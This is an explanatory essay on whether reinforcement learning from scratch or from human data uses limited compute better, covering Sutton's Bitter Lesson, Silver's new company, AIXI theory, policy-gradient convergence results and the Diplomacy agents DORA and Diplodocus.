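# Reinforcement learning from scratch versus starting from human data: which makes better use of limited compute?

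## What does it mean to learn from scratch, and who says it would win?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, and a training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn to imitate an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and go through RL only afterwards. Some prominent researchers think this first stage is a handicap in the long run, and that a system that learned everything from its own attempts would end up more capable than one that began with human text or human games. Even if that is true with unlimited computing power, it may not hold for the machines that exist, because a learner that starts with nothing may need more attempts than anyone can afford.

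### The vocabulary

Noughts and crosses can illustrate most of the terms. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. On the empty board, a policy might put 60% on the centre square, 10% on each corner and almost nothing on the four edge squares. An episode is one complete attempt, here one game. The reward is the number the learner gets for what it did, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After a win, the training algorithm raises the probability of every move the learner made in that game, including the bad ones. Over many games, bad moves appear in more losses than wins, and their probabilities fall.

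An outcome reward is a score given only at the end of the game. A process reward scores steps along the way, such as a tenth of a point for each move that blocks a threat. If the policy beats a certain opponent in 3 games out of 100, its pass rate on that task is 3%, and the sample cost of reaching 50% is the number of games it has to play to get there. The policy's support is the set of moves it makes with non-negligible probability, which on the empty board above are the centre and the corners. Reward can strengthen only the moves the policy tries, so a learner that never opens on an edge square can't learn how good that opening is.

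In self-play, the learner plays against a copy of itself. At first both copies move at random, so each can win some games, whereas a random player would never beat a perfect one. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games get harder as the learner gets better.

Pretraining means training a model to predict the next piece of a large body of mostly human-made data. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the word that came next in the data. The result, before any RL, is called a base model. Asked "What is the capital of France?", a base model may answer, or it may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

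All of this takes arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.2. Passing one input through a network layer that connects 1,000 numbers to 1,000 others takes about a million multiplications and a million additions, or 2 million FLOP. The compute of a training run is the total FLOP across all layers, inputs and repetitions.

### Degrees of dependence on human data

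Learning from scratch, strictly, is RL that begins with random parameters and uses no human examples. A human-data start is any training on human text, games, video or demonstrations that comes before or alongside RL. In practice systems fall along a scale:

- Only rules, a simulator and a reward. The learner gets a place to act and a score, and no record of what any person ever did there. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go this way by self-play. Its successor MuZero did not even begin with the rules, as Kahn noted in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026), although a game engine still had to enforce them.
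- Demonstrations, then RL. The learner first imitates people at the very task it will practise. The original AlphaGo studied the games of strong human players before it played against itself, and a robot may start from recordings of a person guiding its arm.
- A pretrained language model, then RL. The learner first absorbs a vast amount of text, most of it unrelated to the task at hand, and arrives with language, facts and some chance of success on problems that nobody demonstrated to it.

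The source of the reward is separate from the starting point. A system could begin with random parameters and still depend on human raters, and a pretrained model could get all its rewards from a program that checks answers. In the final phase of training a chatbot, human evaluators often give its outputs a thumbs up or down, so human judgement enters a second time. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts this with grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A grounded reward can still come from a person, such as someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good, whereas an expert who approves the recipe on paper is prejudging it.

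The phrase "pure RL" causes confusion because researchers use it both for the first rung of the scale and, loosely, for RL applied directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on human-written solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek did the latter with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's remark that it gave its model only "the right incentives" and that the model worked out problem-solving strategies by itself. That is a fair description of the RL stage, but the model had learned language from human text before that stage began.

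Even learning from scratch depends on people, who invented Go, wrote the simulator and decided that a win is worth one point. Silver and Sutton propose a larger human role for open-ended goals. A user might ask a system to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, adjusting the combination over time according to the user's satisfaction. They present this as a way for a little human data to enable a great deal of autonomous learning. They also point out that experience and human data can overlap, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. So "from scratch" excludes examples of how people do the task, but still allows human design.

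### Two claims, and an invented example

The statement that learning from scratch would win combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that learning from scratch has a higher ceiling, which is the performance a method approaches as its compute grows without limit. The second is that learning from scratch gives worse results below some amount of compute, called the crossover budget.

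A pair of invented curves shows how the two fit together. Let C be compute in arbitrary units, and let loss measure how badly a system does, so that a limit on performance appears as a minimum loss.

```
human-data start:  loss = 0.2 + C^(-0.3)
from scratch:      loss = 50 × C^(-0.3)
```

Starting from human data brings quick improvement, but the loss can never fall below 0.2. Learning from scratch has no such floor, but the part of its loss that compute can remove is 50 times as large at the same compute. The curves meet where 49 × C^(-0.3) = 0.2, which gives C^0.3 = 245 and C of about 9 × 10^7. The last column below raises the handicap from 50 to 500.

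| Compute C | Human-data start | From scratch, handicap 50 | From scratch, handicap 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^4 | 0.263 | 3.15 | 31.5 |
| 10^6 | 0.216 | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| 10^8 | 0.204 | 0.199 | 1.99 |
| 10^10 | 0.201 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 10^12 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.126 |

With the larger handicap, the crossover budget rises to about 2 × 10^11. A tenfold increase in the handicap multiplies that budget by roughly 2,300 because the loss falls so slowly with compute. The height of the floor also matters, though less. Halving it to 0.1, with the handicap back at 50, raises the crossover budget about tenfold. Predicting when learning from scratch would overtake starting from human data therefore requires fairly exact values for quantities that are hard to measure.

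An experiment at C = 10^6 would show the human-data start far ahead, with a loss of 0.216 against 0.79 for learning from scratch, but this gap would be no evidence about the ceiling. The shape of the curves would be evidence, because by then the human-data start has almost stopped improving, while the loss from scratch still drops by a factor of four for every hundredfold increase in compute.

Without the 0.2 floor, the curves never cross. The loss from scratch stays fifty times higher at every budget, and learning from scratch needs about 460,000 times the compute to match any given loss. This assumes both curves have the same exponent. If the loss from scratch fell as C^(-0.4) instead, it would catch up even without a floor, at a compute of around 10^17. So the dispute is about whether human data leaves a lasting floor, how large the handicap of starting from scratch is, and whether both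 methods improve at the same rate.

### The case for experience

Both claims go back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL. Sutton (2019) describes a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term, but later the system plateaus and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from a general method, search or learning, that can make use of much more computation. Sutton makes the finite-budget claim in a parenthesis, where he allows that if computation stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. But he expects computation to grow because it keeps getting cheaper, and he thinks massively more will become available over a period "slightly longer" than a typical research project.

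The toy curves suggest some caution about "slightly longer". Going from the nearer crossing to the farther one takes about eleven doublings of compute, or about 22 years at one doubling every two years. Sutton describes a similar wait in one of his own examples, writing that computer Go followed the same course as computer chess with a delay of 20 years.

Sutton's examples also do not show that learning from scratch is best. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, with little learning. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. These methods replaced hand-written knowledge, but they still learned from large sets of human data, such as recorded speech. On that reading, a language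 model trained on the whole web is a success for the bitter lesson. But Sutton ends by saying he wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

Six years later he and David Silver, who led RL research at Google DeepMind, applied the argument to human data. Silver and Sutton write that imitation can bring a system to human competence in many fields but probably cannot take it far beyond. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and that data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They argue that learning from experience avoids both problems, because a system generates better material to learn from as it improves. They add that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurement. They would let agents learn continuously over months or years, act in the world beyond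 text dialogue, and find ways of reasoning that need not resemble human thought.

To show how human data could limit what a system learns, they imagine systems trained on the thought of earlier periods. A system that learned to reason from people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get past each way of thinking. This is a good argument against using human data alone, but a much weaker one against starting from it, since the physicists who went beyond Newton had studied him first.

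The essay predicts that superhuman systems will learn "predominantly" from experience, which is not the same as learning from scratch. One of its leading examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the essay, AlphaProof started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through RL, a thousand times as many.

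Silver and Sutton also acknowledge the benefits of human data. Earlier RL systems mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II but never moved from closed problems with one clear reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. Models trained on human text gained that breadth and had less need to explore. Here Silver and Sutton come close to conceding the finite-budget claim. They nevertheless believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation, though they do not estimate the resources this would require. They do note that trials in the physical world take time, which more chips cannot eliminate.

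Silver has gone further on his own. In Google DeepMind's podcast *Is Human Data Enough* (April 2025), he called language models powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and said that going beyond it would require AIs to "figure things out for themselves". Kahn, who quotes the remark, counts him among the purists who think AI must discard human knowledge altogether. Kahn illustrates the view with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but it later proved a key to AlphaGo's win. Human raters might well have marked it down. But the version of AlphaGo that found the move had started from human games, so the episode is a reason to doubt human raters as a source of reward and little evidence against starting with human data.

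By November 2025, the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025), described the transition away from human data as "inevitable". In another lecture, which Physics World reported, Silver offered a baby as the model and showed a sped-up film of one picking up toys and putting them down. A baby learns a great deal without a textbook, but it also has a brain shaped by evolution and adults who talk to it, so it is an imperfect model for a network that starts with random parameters.

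### Two companies

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn, citing an unnamed source, quotes him as saying that it aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". British company records show that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up the firm in November 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round to date. Google Cloud is its computing partner (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Four of the six "cofounders" who joined by September came from DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run RL. In 2025 he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. If such algorithms learn from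 fewer attempts, they would reduce the handicap and therefore the crossover budget.

The strictest statement of the aim comes from the company's investors. Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence* describes a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills without relying on human data, beginning with elementary motor skills. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*: "No pre-training. No imitation." These statements announce an investment and are not a technical specification, but taken literally they place the company on the first rung of the scale. Huang and Lin add that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", so someone will have to build that world. They also expect that such a system could rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. A pretrained model gets a good part of those from its training text, whereas the superlearner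 would need training episodes to learn them.

Sutton also has a company, Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. They object more to the fact that models stop learning than to where they start. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they describe agents that keep learning from their own experience for as long as they run. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Part of their reasoning is the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which seems to rule out a purpose-built training world as a complete substitute for the real one. A network that keeps learning tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable" with continual backprop, a training method of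 theirs. They aim to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, so they are betting that learning from experience can become efficient rather than counting on unlimited compute.

### The case for starting from human data

However, some researchers at DeepMind itself, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still believe that language models can go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. These models also learn by more than imitation, since they are usually pretrained and then trained with RL.

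One can defend that recipe with a stronger or a weaker claim. The stronger claim is that human data is necessary, because a network with random parameters, given an open-ended task such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, would produce noise, earn no reward, and have nothing to learn from within any feasible number of attempts. The weaker claim is that learning from scratch might work eventually, but it makes no sense to spend compute reinventing language when the text already exists, and RL can still make the system better than the people it learned from.

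The shortcut view, though weaker, is harder for Silver and Sutton to refute. A single system that learned a broad task from scratch with a tolerable amount of compute would disprove the necessity view. To disprove the shortcut view, they would have to show that starting from human data does lasting damage, because habits absorbed from text keep a system from finding better methods even after a great deal of RL. The 0.2 in the toy curves represents that damage. If RL can undo it, and both methods improve at the same rate, learning from scratch doesn't come out ahead at any compute budget.

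## Would learning from scratch win if compute were unlimited?

Two people can agree that learning from scratch would win with infinite compute and still mean different things by it. The phrase covers at least three situations:

- Unlimited compute and a perfect simulator. The learner can practise as much as it likes, as AlphaZero could in chess, because the simulator follows exactly the rules of the task.
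- Unlimited compute but limited contact with the real world. A drug trial takes years however many chips the laboratory owns, so the learner gets only so many attempts.
- Unlimited compute for everyone. A system that starts from human data can then do as much RL afterwards as a system that starts from nothing.

A comparison is uneven if the system learning from scratch gets unlimited practice while the one starting from human data gets only a fixed stock of text, because only the first system receives the extra compute.

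### AIXI, the ideal case

The best-known formal model of an RL agent with unlimited compute is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter points out that unlimited compute would make it trivial to play perfect chess, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. He proposed AIXI as a definition that covers all of them.

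In this model the environment is an unknown computer program, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Before each action, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It considers every possible program and keeps those that would have returned exactly what it has observed so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so a program that is three bits shorter counts eight times as much.
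3. For every possible plan, including plans that react to later observations, it averages the total future reward over the remaining programs, using these weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

In symbols, with a for actions, x for what comes back, r for the reward contained in x, k for the present step and m for the last step that counts:

```
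a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} max_{a_k+1} Σ_{x_k+1} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m}
          (r_k + ... + r_m) × ξ(a_1 x_1 ... a_m x_m)

ξ(a_1 x_1 ... a_m x_m) = Σ 2^(−length of q), over all programs q
          that return x_1 ... x_m when given a_1 ... a_m
```

The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima select the agent's best action at each later turn. The formula contains no human examples. AIXI starts with only a preference for short programs, a formal version of Occam's razor, so it is close to the purest possible case of learning from scratch.

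Nobody can build it, because no computer can run through every possible program. Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, which takes on the order of t × 2^l computation. If l is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the 2^l factor alone is roughly 10^301.

With unlimited compute, a predictor can learn a lot from little data. AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses the same weighted programs but takes no actions. Solomonoff proved that such a predictor's total squared error over an endless sequence of bits stays below about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source, plus a constant. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total error is at most about 350, apart from that constant, however long the sequence.

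An agent that acts cannot have a guarantee like that, as a simple example from Hutter shows. Suppose the agent's first action is a permanent choice between two doors. Behind one, the reward is 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it is always 0. The left door is the good one in one possible world, and the right door is the good one in another. Whichever door a policy picks, it is wrong in one of these worlds, and no later computation can repair the mistake. A record of what happened when someone else chose would help the agent more than any amount of compute.

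### A bias that never wears off

Such an agent's prior, the preferences it starts with, can also do permanent harm even when every action is reversible. Step 2 measures a program's length in some programming language, and the choice of language determines which programs count as short. This choice adds only a constant number of errors for Solomonoff's predictor, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

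Their construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy, however poor. They define a punishing environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The prior puts most of its weight on this environment. While the agent follows the policy, the normal and punishing environments predict the same observations, so the agent never gets evidence against the punishing one.

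With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the agent assigns the punishing environment a probability of about 91%. Departing from its current policy then has an expected value of at most 0.09, even if doing so would earn the maximum reward in the normal environment. So the agent keeps following that policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will keep getting a third of them right forever, whereas guessing at random would get half.

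They also describe another bad prior, the indifference prior, under which every action looks equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a longer treatment, adds a Gödel prior and shows that it stops the time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

These cases are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves regard the programming languages behind them as unnatural. They also note an important exception, which is that the agent's results do approach the optimum if it can always return to any situation, so that no mistake is final, and it looks far enough ahead. In other cases, extra exploration helps. With Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents this as a way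 to alleviate the problem. But to overcome every prior through exploration, the agent has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

This result favors neither side of the dispute. A strong habit learned from human data could act as the dogma if it keeps the system from trying a better method and discovering that it is better. But a learner without human data also has a starting bias, which comes from its network and training algorithm. The theorem shows that compute alone cannot overcome every starting bias, because the agent must also keep trying things.

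### Policy gradient gets there in the end

AIXI is far from anything researchers train. The practical counterpart is policy gradient, the standard RL update. In the simplest version, the policy is a table with one score for each action in each situation. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so every action keeps some probability, however small. Each update then changes a score in proportion to three factors:

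```
change in score(s, a)  ∝  d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a)
```

Here d(s) is how often the policy reaches situation s, π(a|s) is the probability it currently gives to action a there, and A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better that action is than the policy's average. π(a|s) matters most when choosing a starting point, because if an excellent action has a tiny probability, the update raises that probability only slightly.

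*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proved that the method nevertheless converges to the optimal policy in the table setting. The proof assumes that training has some chance of starting in every situation, that the steps are small, and that the algorithm uses the exact gradient instead of estimating it from sampled episodes. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei et al., 2020) then proved that the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

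A task with a single decision shows what this means for different starts. One action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The formula above then gives these approximate times:

| Starting probability of the better action | Updates until it reaches 90% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 66 |
| 1% | 610 |
| One in a million | 5 million |

All three starts approach 100% and differ only in how long they take. Human data could put a system in any of these rows. If people usually choose the better action, the system starts with a high probability of choosing it and saves time. If people strongly reject it out of tradition, the system may start at one in a million. It would still approach 100% eventually, but a random start, which gives both actions 50%, would be much faster.

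"Eventually" can be a long time, though. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks on which the number of updates is at least of the order of

```
(1/η) × |S|^(2^Ω(1/(1−γ)))
```

where η is the learning rate, |S| the number of situations and γ the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter, so it is 100 when γ is 0.99. The number of situations thus appears with an exponent that itself grows exponentially with how far ahead the learner must look. This holds with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy, before the cost of sampling episodes comes in at all. It doesn't contradict the 1/t rate, which leaves room for an enormous constant that depends on the task.

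The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the intuition that the method stalls when the probability of the best action comes close to zero. This can happen during training even if the starting policy was sensible, because an action that pays off only if later decisions are right will look bad while those decisions are still wrong, and the updates will make it less likely. The survey also describes a penalty that keeps the probability of any action from getting too close to zero. With it, the number of updates grows only polynomially, for example with the square of the number of situations. The exponential time therefore comes from using the plain update on bad tasks, and learning from scratch does not always require it.

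### The same compute for both sides

Under the conditions of these proofs, a human-data start and a random start have the same performance limit, so the permanent floor of 0.2 in the invented curves does not appear. Anyone who believes that human data limits a system even after unlimited RL therefore has to explain which condition fails in practice and why.

Starting from human data could still limit the final policy, even with unlimited compute. A real policy is not a table with separate entries for every situation but a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are situations, so it may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove only weaker guarantees for that case, and where training ends up may depend on where it began. Developers can also add a penalty for departing from the human-trained policy, which restricts the system until they remove it.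 A flawed reward can limit the policy too, but human raters who mark down unfamiliar answers would also hold back a system trained from scratch. Whether any of these problems holds real systems back is an empirical question.

Someone with human data and unlimited compute can train one system starting from the data and another from scratch, test both, and keep the better one. Having the data therefore cannot lower the best achievable performance, as long as the test measures the right thing. A particular training method that uses human data may well have a lower limit than learning from scratch, but with unlimited compute nobody has to use only that method. The lower limit matters most when compute is too scarce to try both approaches.

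### A world bigger than the simulator

The argument so far assumes unlimited practice. In the real world, 1,000 robots each making one attempt a minute would complete about 526 million attempts a year. If a random policy succeeded once in a trillion attempts, the first success would take about 1,900 years on average.

More compute can help an agent learn more from a limited number of attempts, as Solomonoff's bound shows in the ideal case. But the same reasoning favours human data. AIXI would treat a library as more observations, from people who had already spent time doing the experiments. An ideal agent has no reason to refuse observations that use up none of its own attempts, since it can ignore any that don't help. When attempts are limited, text can give an agent some of what it would otherwise have to learn by experiment.

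The other way to get around the shortage is to build a simulator and practise in it. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is a serious obstacle to this. If every simulator leaves something out, a learner that practises in one without limit will become perfect at the simulator, including at exploiting its errors. The hypothesis is also why Sutton and Javed say in the Sequoia Capital interview that they want agents that never stop learning.

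More compute can hold a bigger simulator, but *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it also lets an agent sense the world at higher fidelity, so there is more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more general. Earlier formal versions of the hypothesis gave the agent an explicit limit, such as a small memory, which can look arbitrary and may get in the way of scaling. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside the environment and show that this alone constrains it, whatever its capacity. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, and making the agent bigger also adds to what it has to predict.

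The opposing view comes from the platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on enough varied data converge on a shared picture of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* applies this hypothesis to RL. If it holds, a sufficiently rich range of simulated worlds would come close to the process that generates the real one, and an agent trained in them would work in reality without further training. Investors in Silver's company expect something similar of its training world.

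Neither hypothesis has been proved for actual robots or laboratories. The disagreement also depends on the task, since a chess simulator is exact, while a simulator of a living cell is a model built from past experiments. When the simulator is a model of this kind, unlimited compute does not provide unlimited experience of the real system, and much of the simulator's quality comes from human knowledge.

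### Why two-player games are a special case

The most famous successes of learning from scratch come from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With unlimited compute, human examples are unnecessary in these games. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Self-play can find this strategy without human examples because the strategy does not depend on how humans play.

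The same holds for larger games of this type. Each has a minimax equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and a player who follows it in a balanced game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. If a game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and a player can safely use a strategy from one against an opponent who uses another. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough compute and memory.

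Cooperation is different because an agent has to follow the same conventions as its partners. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but a driver who keeps left in a country that drives on the right will crash. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, mention a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the convention of human drivers rather than its own solution. In the extreme case of language, Bakhtin and colleagues argue that agents trained only with each other would almost certainly not arrive at English, and would do badly with an English speaker, even with infinite compute and memory. This is because the agents would get the same reward for using English as for using any other code that works equally well between them.

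### What happened in Diplomacy

Researchers tested both cases in nearly the same game using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret, and all units move at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly, so players need each other and have to guess each other's intentions. In the no-press version, they can communicate only through their moves. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn.

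Earlier Diplomacy programs relied on human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which was trained on more than 150,000 human games to imitate expert play. SearchBot later added a search one turn ahead to networks trained on human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) then trained an agent called DORA from random initial networks, without human data. On each turn of self-play, DORA computed an approximate equilibrium among a small set of candidate actions and trained its networks toward the result. It looked for moves that its network would never have proposed by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time and keeping the changes that did better.

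The researchers first tried a two-player variant, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but is zero-sum. DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria. DORA had learned superhuman play from scratch, but an opponent that the researchers trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games, so its strategy was still some way from a true equilibrium.

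In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. An agent that did as well as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%. In the table, "Human start" means an agent whose networks learned from human games before self-play.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
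| SearchBot | Human start | 0.5% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a different random start | 7.5% |
| The different DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot scores almost nothing against six copies of DORA, so DORA is not a weak player. But DORA does slightly worse than average against six SearchBots, while the agent that started from human data does very well against them. In the last two rows, two DORA agents that differ only in their random seed each do badly against copies of the other, which suggests that each run settled on its own conventions. More training would make each run better at its own way of playing, but there is no particular reason for that way to become more like the human one.

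Jacob and colleagues looked at the moves themselves. DORA's most probable order matched the human player's only 29.1% of the time, and the human-start agent's 37.8%. So self-play had carried even that agent a long way from human play. Their remedy was a search that maximises

```
expected reward − λ × (distance from the human-trained policy)
```

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With λ at 0.1, the search predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ at 0.001, it outscored search without the penalty by about 5% and predicted human moves better as well. Imitation alone was weak. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the imitation policy scored 7.9% and the search with the penalty 32.9%.

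In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built this penalty into RL itself and tested the result in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one anonymous agent, and each of the four agents played 50 games. The two versions of the new agent, Diplodocus, scored 27% and 26%. An agent trained to respond as well as possible to a model of human play scored 23%, and DORA scored 13%. By Elo rating, the two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

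The margins of error are wide, at three or four percentage points for each agent, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best humans. DORA's 13% is also close to an even share, so it was roughly an average player against people. Still, the same method had beaten top players in games with only one opponent and no one to cooperate with.

In Diplomacy, starting from human data helped little without a continuing penalty for departing from human play. Among a fixed population of programs, an agent that began with human-trained networks and then trained freely scored 15%, hardly more than DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Both freely trained agents moved away from human play as training went on, whereas the penalty kept Diplodocus near human conventions throughout. RL can therefore remove habits learned from human data,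 at least in Diplomacy, but removing them made the agent a worse partner for humans.

Not every game with more than two players causes this trouble. Self-play has worked well in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial and gives players less reason to coordinate. Other researchers have tried to train cooperative agents without human data, using methods meant to avoid arbitrary conventions, and have had some success in simplified settings. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, none of these agents had been competitive with humans in a large cooperative environment.

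A learner that starts from nothing could in principle pick up human conventions by playing with people instead of studying their games. This would still count as learning from scratch, but it would need millions of episodes with human partners, who play at human speed. A simulator could replace those partners only if someone first built it from records of human behavior.

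## How many attempts does reward alone need when the learner starts with nothing?

A learner that starts from random behaviour cannot improve until one of its attempts earns a reward. This takes a few tries on a short task, but the number of tries can multiply with every step added to the task.

### The combination lock

Theorists illustrate the problem with a combination lock. Opening it takes N steps, each a choice among k digits, and the learner gets a reward only if the whole sequence is right. With k = 10 and N = 20, there are 10^20 possible sequences, so random guessing takes 10^20 attempts on average. At a billion attempts a second, this would take about 3,200 years. Remembering every failed sequence would only halve the average, because each failure rules out just one sequence.

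A learner with some prior knowledge needs far fewer attempts. The table shows the expected number for a learner that picks the right digit with the same probability at every step.

| Probability of the right digit at each step | Attempts, 20 steps | Attempts, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (no knowledge) | 10^20 | 10^100 |
| 50% | 1 million | 10^30 |
| 90% | 8 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

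A learner that is right half the time at each step would need about a million attempts to open the 20-step lock, and a fast simulator can run that many. The same learner has no realistic chance of opening the 100-step lock.

Human data can also mislead the learner. Suppose it makes the learner 99% likely to pick the right digit at 19 of the 20 steps, but gives the right digit a probability of only one in a million at the remaining step. The lock then takes about 1.2 million attempts. That is about a million times more than if the data were equally good at every step, but still nearly 10^14 times fewer than random guessing needs. Starting from human data is slower than random guessing only if at least four steps are this bad.

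The blind lock takes exponentially many attempts however the learner explores, but many tasks are easier because the learner can see how far it has got. In a maze, for example, it can remember which turns it has not yet tried in each room. Whether this helps depends on how it explores. A common method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Before the first reward all the estimates are zero, so the learner moves at random and can need exponentially many attempts even when the steps are visible. Optimistic methods treat untried actions as promising and can solve such tasks from scratch in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially, like a fixed power of the task's length. But as Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, these methods need an estimate of how uncertain the learner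 is about each action, which is hard to get from a neural network that works from camera images.

### Working backwards from one demonstration

Now give the learner one recording of someone opening the lock, and the ability to restart from any point along it.

1. Place the learner after the first 19 correct digits. It finds the last digit in at most 10 attempts.
2. Place it after the first 18. It already knows how to finish from the next position, so it again needs at most 10 attempts.
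3. Continue back to the beginning.

The total is at most k × N, or 200 attempts instead of 10^20. For a real lock, copying the digits from the recording would be simpler. Working backwards helps when an exact copy would fail, because the learner practises in situations near the recorded ones and can adapt to small differences.

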